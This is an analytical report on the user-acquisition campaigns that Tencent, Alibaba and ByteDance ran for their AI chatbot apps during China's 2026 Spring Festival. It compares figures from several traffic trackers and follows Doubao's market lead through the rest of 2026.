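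On 4 February, the first day people could withdraw their winnings, the WeChat team stopped Yuanbao's links from opening inside WeChat, citing user complaints. People then had to copy the links into a browser. Tencent later brought the promotion back to WeChat using passphrases instead of links.

Huang called the block a heavy blow on the day it happened, but Yuanbao's weekly users kept rising until 22 February by QuestMobile's count. The block therefore did not stop the campaign from working, though it may have slowed it. WeChat also blocked links to Baidu's and Alibaba's promotions, explaining that such links encourage constant sharing and can lead to harassment (Chen, 2026, *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*). After blocking Yuanbao, Tencent could say it was applying the same rule to everyone.

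### Alibaba pays for the tea

Alibaba announced a budget of 3 billion yuan, three times Tencent's, and started its campaign on Friday, 6 February. Anyone who downloaded or updated Qwen got a 25-yuan voucher, enough for a milk tea, and could earn more by inviting friends. More than 300,000 drink shops accepted the vouchers, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026).

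People spent the voucher inside Qwen, through the ordering service Alibaba had introduced in January. Alibaba had also just connected Qwen to its grocery chain Freshippo, its online supermarket and its ticketing service, Damai. A member of the Qwen team told Chen, in *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year*, that the aim was to make the assistant part of people's everyday spending. Alibaba's giveaway therefore did much more than Tencent's cash to teach people the habits the company wanted them to keep.

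Qwen took 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in the first nine. The event page stopped working in several parts of the country, and Alibaba said it was "urgently adding resources". A second wave, with cash prizes of up to 2,888 yuan, began on 13 February. Alibaba extended the vouchers' expiry date from 23 February to 28 February, and then to 3 March.

According to Alibaba's own account of the first six days, given in *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026), nearly half the orders came from counties and rural areas, and 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase. By 23 February the total had reached about 200 million orders, including 102 million cups of tea and coffee. The pace slowed from about 20 million orders a day in the first six days to about 7 million a day after that.

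Alibaba said that more than 130 million people had bought something through Qwen by 17 February. If the number of buyers hardly changed in the following week, each placed about 1.5 orders on average. Most seem to have used a voucher or two and not yet made a habit of shopping through Qwen.

### Doubao at the gala

ByteDance relied mainly on television. Volcano Engine, its cloud arm, was the official AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, which families across China watch on the state broadcaster CCTV. Doubao was much more visible than Volcano Engine during the broadcast, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). Doubao was named in slogans and had a part in comedy sketches. Viewers could use it to translate lyrics or find out about a performance.

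To encourage people to open the app, ByteDance also let them draw for cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan from 13 to 16 February. It offered 100,000 technology prizes too, including robots, drones and smart speakers. On gala night, 16 February, users made more than 50 million themed portraits of themselves and 100 million New Year greetings.

ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao that night. QuestMobile estimated that 144.5 million people used the app that day, which works out to about 13 interactions each. ByteDance did not define an interaction, so the total may include much besides questions.

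Usage peaked at 9:46 p.m., after a presenter invited viewers to take part. Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in a minute, only about 1.8 times the average rate in December, when ByteDance's models handled 50 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 billion a minute.

The gala suited Doubao, which ordinary people of all ages could use. Diandian Data found that Doubao's users were spread fairly evenly across age groups, with a much higher share over 50 than similar apps. A large share of Qwen's users were aged 24 to 30, which Diandian Data attributes to the free tea, and nearly half of Yuanbao's were between 31 and 40. But Doubao may already have had many older users before the gala.

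Alibaba attracted more discussion online. Deep News' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* (2026) counted 371 trending topics about AI models on the social network Weibo from 1 to 18 February, of which 190 were about Alibaba's Qwen.

### The regulator's warning

On 13 February China's market regulator summoned seven internet platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin. Cheng's *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (2026) reports that the regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, pricing and consumer rights, run their promotions in a more orderly way and stop "cutthroat competition". On 14 February it issued antitrust guidelines covering practices such as selling below cost, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

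*China regulatory update* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, presents the meeting as a response to the AI giveaways, but at one point says only that it "may have been related" to them. This caution is sensible because the regulator also summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's rapid-delivery service, and in 2025 it had twice called in delivery companies over their competition for customers. Alibaba's campaign was both an AI giveaway and part of the delivery competition, since its vouchers promoted an AI app by subsidising deliveries.

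The warning had little visible effect on the campaigns. Doubao's cash draws and the second wave of Qwen's giveaway began on the day of the meeting, and Alibaba later extended its vouchers.

### How close Qwen came

QuestMobile estimated daily use of the four apps throughout the campaigns. The starting points in the table differ because the campaigns began on different dates.

| App | Daily users before | Highest daily total | Gain | Highest weekly total |
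|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | 60.5 million | 253 million (16 to 22 February) |
| Qwen | 7.07 million (5 February) | 73.52 million (7 February) | 66.5 million | 165 million (9 to 15 February) |
| Yuanbao | about 7 million (January average) | 40.54 million (16 February) | 33.5 million | 56 million (16 to 22 February) |
| Ernie | 627,000 (average for the year to date) | 826,000 | 0.2 million | 3.4 million (9 to 15 February) |

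Wallstreetcn's summary of the Morgan Stanley review gives Qwen 17 million daily users before the campaign, more than twice QuestMobile's figure for 5 February. But the summary also gives 17 million as Qwen's average weekly users for the year to date. The two figures can both be right only if everyone who used Qwen in a given week opened it every day.

The 17 million figure is almost certainly a count of weekly users. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report for the investment bank Nomura, also uses QuestMobile's data and gives Qwen an average of 5.7 million daily users in January. If Qwen had 17 million weekly users, they opened it on a little over two days a week on average, which is plausible for a new app.

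The correction raises Qwen's gain from 56.5 million to 66.5 million daily users, more than Doubao's 60.5 million. This difference means little, because Doubao's total was already rising before its campaign, from a January average of about 74.5 million to 84 million on 10 February. From its January average to its peak, Doubao gained 70 million daily users, while Qwen gained about 68 million.

Qwen nearly overtook Doubao on the second day of the tea giveaway. It rose from 58.5 million users on 6 February to 73.5 million on 7 February, when Doubao had 78.7 million. The gap was about 7 percent of Doubao's total, too narrow to say safely that Doubao stayed ahead, although AICPB put Qwen's peak much lower in figures that Pan and Goh reported for Reuters.

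The comparison also covered a weekend when a competitor was running a giveaway and ByteDance had not yet started its cash draws, which began six days later.

QuestMobile classed only 27 percent of Qwen's users on 7 February as taking part in the promotion. But the app had just 7 million users two days earlier, so many of the other 54 million had probably also opened it for the free tea, then failed to get through or decided not to order.

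Qwen's surge lasted longer than a weekend. Qwen had 134 million users in the week of the launch and 165 million the next week, not far below Doubao's weekly average of 179 million for the year to date. In the holiday week of the gala, Doubao's total rose to 253 million while Qwen's fell to 127 million, about half as many.

Tencent reported higher numbers for Yuanbao than QuestMobile did. It claimed more than 50 million daily users at the peak and 114 million monthly users, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). Even Tencent's daily figure is well below QuestMobile's peak daily counts for Doubao and Qwen.

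### What an extra user cost

Dividing Morgan Stanley's estimate of each company's spending by the number of daily users its app had gained at the peak gives a rough cost per additional daily user.

| App | Estimated spending | Extra daily users at the peak | Yuan per extra user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | at least 1.5 billion yuan | 60.5 million | at least 25 |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million | 30 |
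| Qwen | about 5 billion yuan | 66.5 million | 75 |

Alibaba appears to have paid about three times as much as ByteDance for each extra user, but both estimates are rough. Morgan Stanley estimated Qwen's cost at 5 billion yuan by multiplying 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which assumes that every order used a full voucher. It expected other marketing costs to raise the total. The marketing data firm DataEye estimated 6 billion yuan, or about 90 yuan per extra user. Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan would work out to 45 yuan per extra user.

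For Doubao, the 1.5 billion yuan covers only the 100,000 technology prizes. It excludes the cash and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the gala, so Morgan Stanley thought the true total was far higher. But 1.5 billion yuan is 15,000 yuan per prize, which seems high for prizes that included smart speakers. DataEye put the whole Doubao campaign at 1.5 to 2 billion yuan. ByteDance would have had to spend about 4.5 billion yuan to match Qwen's cost per added user.

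A single day's peak is also a poor measure of what the campaigns achieved, because someone who used an app once counts as much as someone who used it every day for two weeks. Shi and Guo's monthly averages avoid this problem. From January to February, Doubao's average daily users rose by 21.3 million, to 95.8 million. Yuanbao's rose by 10.2 million, to 17.2 million, and Qwen's by about 32 million, to 38 million.

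Over the 28 days of February, Qwen had about 900 million extra visits, Doubao about 600 million and Yuanbao about 290 million, counting each person at most once a day per app. On the same spending estimates, each extra visit cost Alibaba about 5.5 yuan, Tencent 3.5 yuan and ByteDance at least 2.5 yuan. Qwen's visits were still the most expensive, but they cost about twice as much as Doubao's rather than three times. Some of this growth would have happened without the campaigns, so the true cost of each visit they generated was higher for all three companies.

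The largest omission from these sums is the orders that Alibaba gained along with users. Its vouchers paid for some 200 million orders, many of them through its own delivery service, which was competing with Meituan and JD.com. Part of the 5 billion yuan therefore subsidized Alibaba's delivery business, and delivery companies were already paying subsidies of this kind. ByteDance got no orders in return for its drones and robots. The sums also exclude computing costs and any free promotion that Doubao received on Douyin and Yuanbao received on WeChat.

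### Time spent and users who stayed

Morgan Stanley compared the three largest campaigns on user numbers, time spent and retention. Doubao ranked first in user numbers, followed by Qwen and Yuanbao, and first in time spent, followed by Yuanbao and Qwen.

In the week of the gala, Doubao's users averaged 8.7 minutes a day in the app, down from 10.2 minutes before. Yuanbao's daily average over three weeks in February was about 6.5 minutes, roughly a third less than in January. Qwen's fell from 6.3 minutes to 3 in the gala week, its lowest ever, after briefly rising to 7 in the week the giveaway began.

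These averages partly reflect how much each app grew, because new users tend to spend less time in an app than established ones and made up a much larger share of Qwen's users than of Doubao's. A rough correction is to assume that established users kept their old habits and that their number equaled each app's average weekly user total for the year. New users would then have spent about 5 minutes a day on Doubao and 2.5 minutes on Qwen, so Doubao held people's attention better even after allowing for its slower growth.

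However, a short visit to a shopping assistant can be successful, since someone who orders tea in a minute has no reason to stay longer. The time figures suggest that most of Qwen's new users used it for little besides shopping, but they do not show that people disliked it.

Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen first on the third measure, retention, with Doubao second and Yuanbao last. All three lost users after 16 February. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) describes how Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained, while Doubao settled above its pre-holiday level. Qwen stayed furthest above its pre-holiday level.

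Morgan Stanley warned that the extended vouchers were probably raising Qwen's total. People could still use them until 3 March, the day Wallstreetcn published its two summaries of the review. When Morgan Stanley compared the three apps, Doubao's and Yuanbao's main promotions had ended but Qwen's was still running, so the figures can't show how many people Qwen kept. The finding about Doubao is more reliable because the cash draws and the gala were over by 17 February, although interest in the video model Seedance 2.0 may also have raised Doubao's numbers.

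Before Alibaba's campaign began, the internet analyst Zhang Shule told Chen that red envelopes were unlikely to change market shares much. He was right about first place. In March, when the vouchers were valid on only three days, Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the second-largest app, according to Zhu's *China's AI app market* (2026). But he underestimated how many users Alibaba's spending could win for Qwen, which rose from a minor app in December to second among Chinese chatbots by daily users in February. Zhu found that Qwen was still the fastest-growing of the large apps after the holiday.

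## Why the trackers disagree about February 2026

On 25 February 2026, AICPB, the website that ranks AI products, published daily user counts for the holiday that differ widely from QuestMobile's. Pan and Goh reported AICPB's counts for Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao in Reuters. The table compares both trackers' counts with figures from the companies or their insiders.

| Daily users | AICPB | QuestMobile | Company or insiders |
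|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, before the gala | about 25 million (early February) | about 84 million (10 February) | over 100 million (December) |
| Doubao, peak | over 100 million (16 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | – |
| Qwen, before its giveaway | under 10 million (early February) | 7.07 million (5 February) | – |
| Qwen, peak | 30 million (16 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) | – |
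| Yuanbao, before the gala | 20 million (early February) | about 7 million (January average) | – |
| Yuanbao, peak | 50 million (16 February) | 40.5 million (16 February) | over 50 million |

The 25 million figure for Doubao is calculated from Reuters' report that the app passed 100 million on 16 February, about four times its early-February level.

AICPB's figures are well below QuestMobile's for Doubao before the gala and for Qwen at its peak, but above them for Yuanbao. A tracker that missed a fixed share of China's phones would undercount all three apps by about the same proportion, so that alone can't explain the pattern, and each app needs its own explanation.

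The trackers' Yuanbao figures differ partly because they cover different dates. QuestMobile's 7 million is an average for January, before Tencent began giving away cash on 1 February. AICPB's figure is from early February, so it probably already includes people who came for the money.

### Doubao's starting point

The 25 million figure is far below other estimates of Doubao's daily use that winter. QuestMobile's average for January was about 74.5 million, and insiders had put the total above 100 million in December. The insiders' number may have been a one-day peak or have included web use, but neither possibility would explain the gap between QuestMobile's figure and the 25 million.

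The low figure of 25 million daily users is even harder to accept given QuestMobile's December total of 155 million weekly users. At 25 million users a day, Doubao would have had 175 million visits in a week, counting each person once a day, or an average of 1.13 days per weekly user. At most about one user in eight could then have opened the app on a second day. QuestMobile's January average gives a more believable 3.4 days.

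QuestMobile counted 172 million monthly Doubao users in September 2025, and AICPB counted about 168 million in November. Because these figures are close, the problem seems to be in AICPB's daily figure or in the way Reuters reported it, rather than in QuestMobile overestimating Doubao's size.

If the low figure is right, Yuanbao would also have been ahead of Doubao for several days, unless Doubao was already growing quickly before ByteDance's cash draws began on 13 February. AICPB found that Yuanbao rose steadily from 20 million daily users in early February to 50 million on 16 February, so it would have passed 25 million well before the gala. Such a lead would have been major news, but Pan and Goh don't mention one.

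The fourfold increase is therefore probably a mistake, or a comparison between two different kinds of count. This is an inference, since Reuters did not give the early-February number. The starting number matters for judging the gala's effect, because if Doubao started from QuestMobile's 75 to 84 million, it had to grow by only about a fifth to a third to pass 100 million.

### Qwen's peak

The trackers agree that Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users before the tea giveaway, but they disagree about what happened next. QuestMobile found 73.5 million users on the second day, while AICPB found a peak of 30 million on New Year's Eve, nine days later. Alibaba had not disclosed official numbers that could settle the difference when Michigan Public (2026) covered the giveaway.

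Alibaba did publish order numbers, and these fit QuestMobile's estimate better than AICPB's. Qwen took about 120 million orders in the first six days of the promotion, or 20 million a day. QuestMobile classed 27 percent of Qwen's users on 7 February as taking part in the promotion, which also comes to about 20 million people. If Qwen had 30 million users, AICPB's maximum, two-thirds of them would have had to place an order on an average day, assuming one order each. That is possible, since some people placed several orders, but it seems high for a promotion whose page kept failing.

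The timing also supports QuestMobile's account. Qwen received 10 million orders in the first nine hours of its giveaway, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the promotion pushed the app to the top of Apple's free download chart. A promotion that started so fast is unlikely to have had its busiest day on New Year's Eve, when Doubao was on national television.

AICPB's monthly ranking gives a rather different picture of Qwen than its daily counts do. According to Yicai (2026), the ranking put Qwen third in the world in February, behind ChatGPT and Doubao, with 203 million monthly users and growth of 552 percent. An English version of the item gives 2.03 billion users, evidently a mistranslation, since that is more than the population of China.

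Qwen could have had 203 million users in a month without ever exceeding 30 million in a day. Even if it had reached 30 million every day from 6 February, the average user would have opened it on fewer than four days that month. That is plausible for people who used the app to collect a free drink or two.

The growth rate implies that AICPB counted about 31 million monthly users for Qwen in January. Xsignal counted 72 million that month and 322 million in February, according to 杜 and 罗. AICPB's count was well below Xsignal's in both months, which suggests a lasting difference in what the two count. Both trackers found that Qwen's monthly total grew several times over.

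AICPB's low figure for Qwen's peak also makes the app look better at keeping users. By AICPB's count, Qwen had 22 million daily users on 21 February, only 27 percent below the peak. AICPB credited this retention to "practical, everyday use cases", but those still included redeeming Alibaba's vouchers for free tea, which remained valid until 3 March.

### Yuanbao and Tencent's own count

Yuanbao is the only one of the three apps whose company published user figures for the campaign. Tencent announced more than 50 million daily users and 114 million monthly users when its giveaway ended. 杜 and 罗 note that Tencent used its own definitions for both.

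Tencent's daily figure matches AICPB's almost exactly, while QuestMobile's 40.5 million is about a fifth lower. The match may not be independent evidence of AICPB's accuracy, because Tencent released its number before AICPB published and AICPB could have used it. AICPB also reported that Qwen users placed nearly 200 million orders, close to Alibaba's own total. An outside tracker would find it very hard to count orders inside another company's app, so AICPB probably took at least this number from Alibaba.

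QuestMobile's lower number is consistent with Tencent's. QuestMobile ranks the standalone app, while Tencent may also count people who used Yuanbao in a browser or opened its promotion from a link in WeChat. Because the campaign spread through links, this difference could plausibly explain a gap of 10 million people.

The monthly figures are compatible too. QuestMobile counted 56 million weekly users for Yuanbao in the week of the gala, about half of Tencent's monthly total. By Xsignal's count, Qwen had a similar ratio in December, when it too was attracting many people who came only once or twice.

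Xsignal's February figure for Yuanbao is higher than Tencent's. 杜 and 罗 report 79 million monthly users in June, almost 40 percent fewer than in February, so the February total must have been roughly 125 to 130 million. An outsider should miss some users that the company can count, but Tencent published its total before the month was over, and Xsignal may have counted some people twice if they used both the app and the website.

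### Second place depends on the period

AICPB ranked Yuanbao second and Qwen third by their highest daily totals, while QuestMobile ranked Qwen second and Yuanbao third. Data from a third tracker, MoonFox, seems to support AICPB's ranking. Nikkei Asia reported from that data that Doubao was the biggest winner in the holiday race for new users, followed by Yuanbao.

Over the whole month, though, AICPB also ranked Qwen second in China. Xsignal's February total for Qwen was about two and a half times Yuanbao's, and QuestMobile's daily average for the month was 38 million for Qwen and 17.2 million for Yuanbao. Yuanbao may have had the busier single day, but all three trackers showed Qwen as the larger app in February.

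The usual explanation for such reversals is that the trackers use different samples, but here the campaigns matter as well. Tencent let Yuanbao users draw for cash every day, which gave them a reason to keep coming back. Alibaba's vouchers brought in a great many people who needed to open the app only once or twice. A daily count therefore favours Yuanbao more than a monthly count does.

### What the trackers may be counting differently

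AICPB does not appear to have publicly explained how it estimates daily users. Reuters calls the data a "private survey" and gives no sample size or definition of an active user. Without these details, we can test how much the usual causes could contribute, but we can't establish which of them applies.

Trackers often differ in whether they count website use. AICPB ranks websites in a separate monthly list, as 36氪's *Claude奔10亿、DeepSeek破5亿、3D生成双雄飙升47%* (2026) shows, and Reuters refers to "the Doubao app", so the February counts probably exclude the web. Other firms define use more broadly. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combines apps, websites and individuals' direct use of the models through APIs.

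Xsignal counted 468 million monthly users for the Doubao app alone in June 2026 and 528 million with the website, according to 虎嗅网's *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告* (2026). The website therefore added about 13 percent. Qwen's website added a similar proportion, raising its total from 180 million to just over 200 million. These are monthly figures from a later period, but they don't suggest that websites could triple Doubao's daily total.

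Trackers can also count a person with two phones twice. The national survey of internet use that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) has run since 1997 offers a way to estimate the effect. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) puts the number of people using the internet on mobile phones at 1.121 billion in December 2025. QuestMobile's total of 1.28 billion internet users is 14 percent higher, and iResearch's total of 1.462 billion devices is 30 percent higher. CNNIC leaves out children under six, which accounts for some of the difference.

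Duplicate devices might therefore inflate a tracker's totals by roughly 10 to 30 percent. This can't explain the gap between QuestMobile's figure and Tencent's, because QuestMobile's is lower. It also can't explain why QuestMobile's peak for Qwen was more than twice AICPB's when the trackers had agreed on Qwen's size a few days earlier.

Different definitions of an active user are a more likely explanation for the disagreement over Qwen. QuestMobile may count anyone who opens an app, while AICPB may require a minimum length of visit or some use of the assistant. Such a requirement would exclude people who opened Qwen on 7 February but could not reach the voucher page. This is only a guess, however, and the same rule should have reduced Yuanbao's total too, because many people opened that app just to draw for cash. The explanation would fit both apps only if AICPB took Yuanbao's number from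 Tencent.

Some disagreement between trackers is normal even without a giveaway. QuestMobile gave Doubao 382 million monthly users in its ranking for the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网, while Xsignal's June total for the app alone was 23 percent higher. The figures may cover different months in a period of growth. Gaps of this size are common, so only the much larger differences over Doubao's starting point and Qwen's peak need a special explanation.

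### What the national survey can check

CNNIC also asked about AI, but its method differs from the trackers'. It telephones randomly generated numbers in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, interviews residents aged six and over, and weights the answers to match official population statistics. CNNIC puts the largest sampling error for percentages at 0.64 points, at 95 percent confidence.

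CNNIC estimated that 602 million people in China, or 42.8 percent of the population, had used generative AI by December 2025. That total is 353 million higher than a year earlier and has a sampling error of about 9 million either way. CNNIC counts anyone who used such a product at least once in the previous six months, so its total should be much higher than a daily or monthly count.

Of these people, 86 percent, or about 518 million, had used an AI app. QuestMobile's peak of 144.5 million daily users for Doubao is 28 percent of that group, and its total of 253 million for the gala week is almost half. AICPB's 100 million is 19 percent. All three figures are possible, particularly as the number of AI users was growing and the holiday promotions brought in more.

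Xsignal's figure of 322 million monthly Qwen users in February is harder to accept. It equals 62 percent of the number of people who used any AI app in the second half of 2025, and Qwen was still small in December. The survey does not disprove the figure, because free tea may have attracted people who had never used AI, but some double counting seems likely.

The survey report gives no totals for individual apps, so it can't show whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second. It is more useful for judging how trackers categorize AI use. QuestMobile counted 287 million monthly users of standalone AI apps in September 2025. That is compatible with 518 million people having used AI apps over six months, since many people use them only occasionally.

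The two sources differ much more on AI features inside other apps. QuestMobile counted 706 million monthly users in September, but only 22.8 percent of CNNIC's AI users, or about 137 million people, reported using such features over six months. Many people presumably see an AI answer in a search app without thinking of it as using AI. They are much more likely to know that they have opened Doubao, so the survey supports the trackers' counts of standalone apps more than their counts of in-app AI.

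### How to read "more than 100 million daily users"

AICPB and QuestMobile both put Doubao well ahead on 16 February, the night of the gala, and MoonFox named it the biggest winner of the holiday. AICPB also ranked it first in China for the month. Its first place that night and over February as a whole is therefore well supported. It is less certain that Doubao led every day, because QuestMobile put Qwen only 7 percent behind on 7 February.

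The size of the lead is much less certain. On each app's highest day, Doubao had about twice as many users as Qwen by QuestMobile's count and more than three times as many by AICPB's. It had about 3.6 times as many as Yuanbao by QuestMobile's count and a little over twice as many by AICPB's, if Doubao's peak was not far above 100 million.

That last condition is needed because "more than 100 million" gives only a minimum. AICPB's peak for Doubao could have been 101 million or 140 million, so its figure does not conflict with QuestMobile's 144.5 million. The two trackers do disagree about how many users Doubao had before the gala.

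Others also repeated the phrase without its date. Pan and Goh reported that Doubao passed 100 million on 16 February and that its daily total then fell. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the app had "100 million daily active users over the Chinese New Year holiday", which could easily be read as an average for all nine days. AICPB's published figures don't support that reading. QuestMobile's average for the whole of February was 95.8 million, so on its estimate 100 million was close to a typical day's total that month and far below the peak.

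In December, ByteDance insiders said Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, the same round number that AICPB gave for February. Because the two figures come from different sources, comparing them doesn't show whether Doubao grew between those months or whether the gala added users.

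## March to December 2026: whether the lead lasted

Doubao stayed first after the holiday campaigns ended, and by QuestMobile's count it pulled slightly further ahead of Qwen in the spring. In March it had more monthly users than Qwen and DeepSeek combined, according to Sina's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). The later QuestMobile totals in the table come from TMTPost for May, 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) for June and 凤凰网 again for September.

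| Month in 2026 | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek | Doubao as a multiple of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 345 million | 166 million | 127 million | 2.1 |
| May | 368 million | 162 million | 127 million | 2.3 |
| June | 382 million | 167 million | 130 million | 2.3 |
| September | 419 million | – | – | – |

The 382 million figure for Doubao is from June, although some reports, including TechNode's in July, date it to May. The May ranking gave Doubao 368 million users, and TechNode also reported that it added 13.78 million in June, which brings the total to 382 million. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) also dates the totals of 499 million for all AI-native apps and 755 million for phone makers' assistants to June.

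Doubao gained 101 million users in the first quarter, so it must have had about 244 million in December 2025. It then gained about 37 million from March to June and, if the September figure is comparable, another 37 million from June to September.

That comparison is somewhat uncertain because the September figure comes from a ranking of ByteDance's own apps, and QuestMobile's company totals in the same report combine apps with mini-programs, which run inside other apps such as WeChat. But Douyin had 1.029 billion users in both the mid-year ranking and the September one, so any difference in coverage was probably small.

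Doubao fell behind another ByteDance app, Hongguo, a free app for short serial dramas. Hongguo had 14 million fewer users than Doubao in June and 11 million more in September. Caixin's *QuestMobile报告* (2026) reports that Hongguo grew by 82 percent in a year. Doubao grew faster, from 172 million users to 419 million.

QuestMobile published the September figures on 3 November, so Doubao's lead in October, November and early December is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because Qwen was 215 million users behind in June and had grown on that scale only once, during a promotion in which Alibaba paid for people's tea.

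### What remained of the holiday gains

In early March, Morgan Stanley could not tell how many users Qwen would keep, because Alibaba's vouchers were still valid. Later QuestMobile data, reported by Sina, showed that Qwen had about 30 million daily users after the holiday and Yuanbao about 9 million, up from about 7 million each before their campaigns. Qwen therefore kept a daily audience about four times as large as before, while Yuanbao kept very few of the users it had gained through Tencent's 1 billion yuan campaign.

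Sina also puts Doubao's daily users after the holiday peak at about 140 million, which can't be right for February. QuestMobile's average for the month was 95.8 million. If Doubao had stayed at 140 million from the gala onwards, it would have averaged only about 57 million a day in the first half of the month, but QuestMobile counted 78.7 million on 7 February.

Daily use could have risen again in March, but the same article gives Doubao's average activity rate for the first quarter as 33.5 percent, which suggests a lower total. If this rate means daily users as a share of monthly users, Doubao had about 116 million daily users in March. That would still be more than 50 percent above January.

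In Xsignal's monthly series, which combines apps and websites, Qwen rose from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million before passing 200 million again in June. It dropped to 177 million in July, according to 杜 and 罗's report for that month.

Even the July total was about 105 million above January's. If the giveaway brought in all of these users, Alibaba's estimated 5 billion yuan works out to about 48 yuan each. That is less than the 75 yuan it spent per extra daily user at the peak, but a monthly user may open the app only once in the month.

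Xsignal counted 79 million monthly Yuanbao users in June. QuestMobile's figures imply a little over 50 million in May, because the four largest apps had just over 710 million users between them, counting people who used more than one app once for each.

### The lead by other trackers' counts

Other sources report both higher and lower totals for Doubao than QuestMobile does. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, reports much lower numbers from Analysys Qianfan, another Chinese tracker. Xsignal's half-year study, published by 虎嗅网, gives app-only figures.

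| Tracker and month | What it counted | Doubao | Qwen | Doubao as a multiple of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysys Qianfan, July | App | 338 million | 145 million | 2.3 |
| QuestMobile, June | App | 382 million | 167 million | 2.3 |
| Xsignal, June | App | 468 million | 180 million | 2.6 |
| Xsignal, July | App and website | 529 million | 177 million | 3.0 |

The highest and lowest totals for Doubao differ by 191 million users, more than Qwen's whole user base by QuestMobile's count. The trackers agree much more closely on the ratio between the two apps, which is what matters for the lead, and all of them gave Doubao more than twice as many users as Qwen. In Xsignal's July data, Alibaba's other large assistant, Quark, had 192 million users, more than Qwen, but the two combined had fewer than Doubao.

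The trackers disagree about whether Doubao was still growing. QuestMobile found that it grew 11 percent between March and June. Xsignal found that it had stayed at around 500 million users since March and gained only 0.17 percent in July. Analysys Qianfan found that the whole market shrank 0.4 percent in June, its first fall in 12 months, then grew 1.8 percent in July.

QuestMobile's data for August suggests that growth continued. *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) reports that generative AI apps had 537 million monthly users that month, up 87.5 percent from a year earlier. AI-native apps had 499 million in June, up 85.4 percent. The two labels probably refer to the same category, since the growth rates are so similar. If so, the category gained 38 million users in two months.

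Xsignal found that 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users in July. DeepSeek's user base fell by 15.9 percent to 139 million, its largest monthly loss of the year. School holidays may explain part of the decline, since ByteDance's homework app, Doubao Aixue, lost 40 percent of its users. Doubao held steady, perhaps because people use it for many things besides schoolwork.

Doubao also kept its users after it stopped being the most talked-about app. 杜 and 罗 rank AI apps by how much attention they receive across different media. Doubao led this ranking for nine months until March, but Qwen overtook it in April, and by May Doubao was third. Its monthly user total still reached a record in June, presumably because most people who use an assistant every day open it whether or not it is in the news.

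### How often people used Doubao

QuestMobile's autumn report also measured how much people used each app. Sina's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) gives the September averages and the change since June. The June figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Average per user | Doubao | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in June | about 76.7 | about 62.3 |
| Uses in September | 72.0 | 65.9 |
| Minutes in June | about 144 | about 125 |
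| Minutes in September | 132.5 | 136.7 |

Yuanbao's users averaged 38.7 uses in September and Kimi's 26.2. Qwen and Baidu's Ernie each averaged fewer than 20. Doubao ranked first in uses per user, but DeepSeek had overtaken it in time spent.

Doubao's averages fell while DeepSeek's rose. This could be a warning for ByteDance, but new users may have lowered Doubao's average, as they probably did in February. Multiplying the averages by QuestMobile's monthly user totals gives about 29.3 billion uses of Doubao in June and 30.2 billion in September, a rise of about 3 percent, while the number of users rose by about 10 percent.

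Doubao had 382 million users in June and 37 million more by September. If the June users had kept their old habits, the newcomers would have used the app about 24 times each in September, which is close to Kimi's average and plausible for new users. But they would have spent only about 17 minutes each on it, or some 40 seconds per use. That is harder to believe, so established users probably spent a little less time on Doubao too.

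DeepSeek's average may have risen for the opposite reason. Xsignal's July figures show that the app was losing users, and the least active users tend to leave first. Losing the least active tenth of its users could raise DeepSeek's average by as much as 11 percent without anyone using it more. QuestMobile's September averages can't show whether this happened, and they don't prove that people were moving from Doubao to DeepSeek.

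Both apps had seen much larger increases earlier in the year. Doubao's average rose by about 40 percent by June, from 54.8 uses per user a month in the first quarter. DeepSeek's rose by almost half from 41.7 in March. People may well have found more to do with AI that spring. QuestMobile may also have changed how it counted a use, since two rival apps rarely jump so far at the same time.

Doubao's lead was much larger when measured by usage than by number of users. In June it accounted for about 63 percent of all uses of AI-native apps and 60 percent of the time people spent in them, based on QuestMobile's averages for the category. DeepSeek had about 18 percent of each.

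The difference from Qwen is the most striking. In June Doubao had 2.3 times as many users as Qwen. If Qwen still had about 167 million users in September, an average of fewer than 20 uses each would total less than 3.4 billion, about a ninth of Doubao's total. Many people had evidently kept Qwen on their phones after the giveaway without making it their main assistant. However, frequent use matters less for a shopping assistant.

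### The cost of scale

The Doubao models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025 and more than 120 trillion a day by March 2026. In June, Volcano Engine reported a daily total above 180 trillion, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, according to 杜 and 罗.

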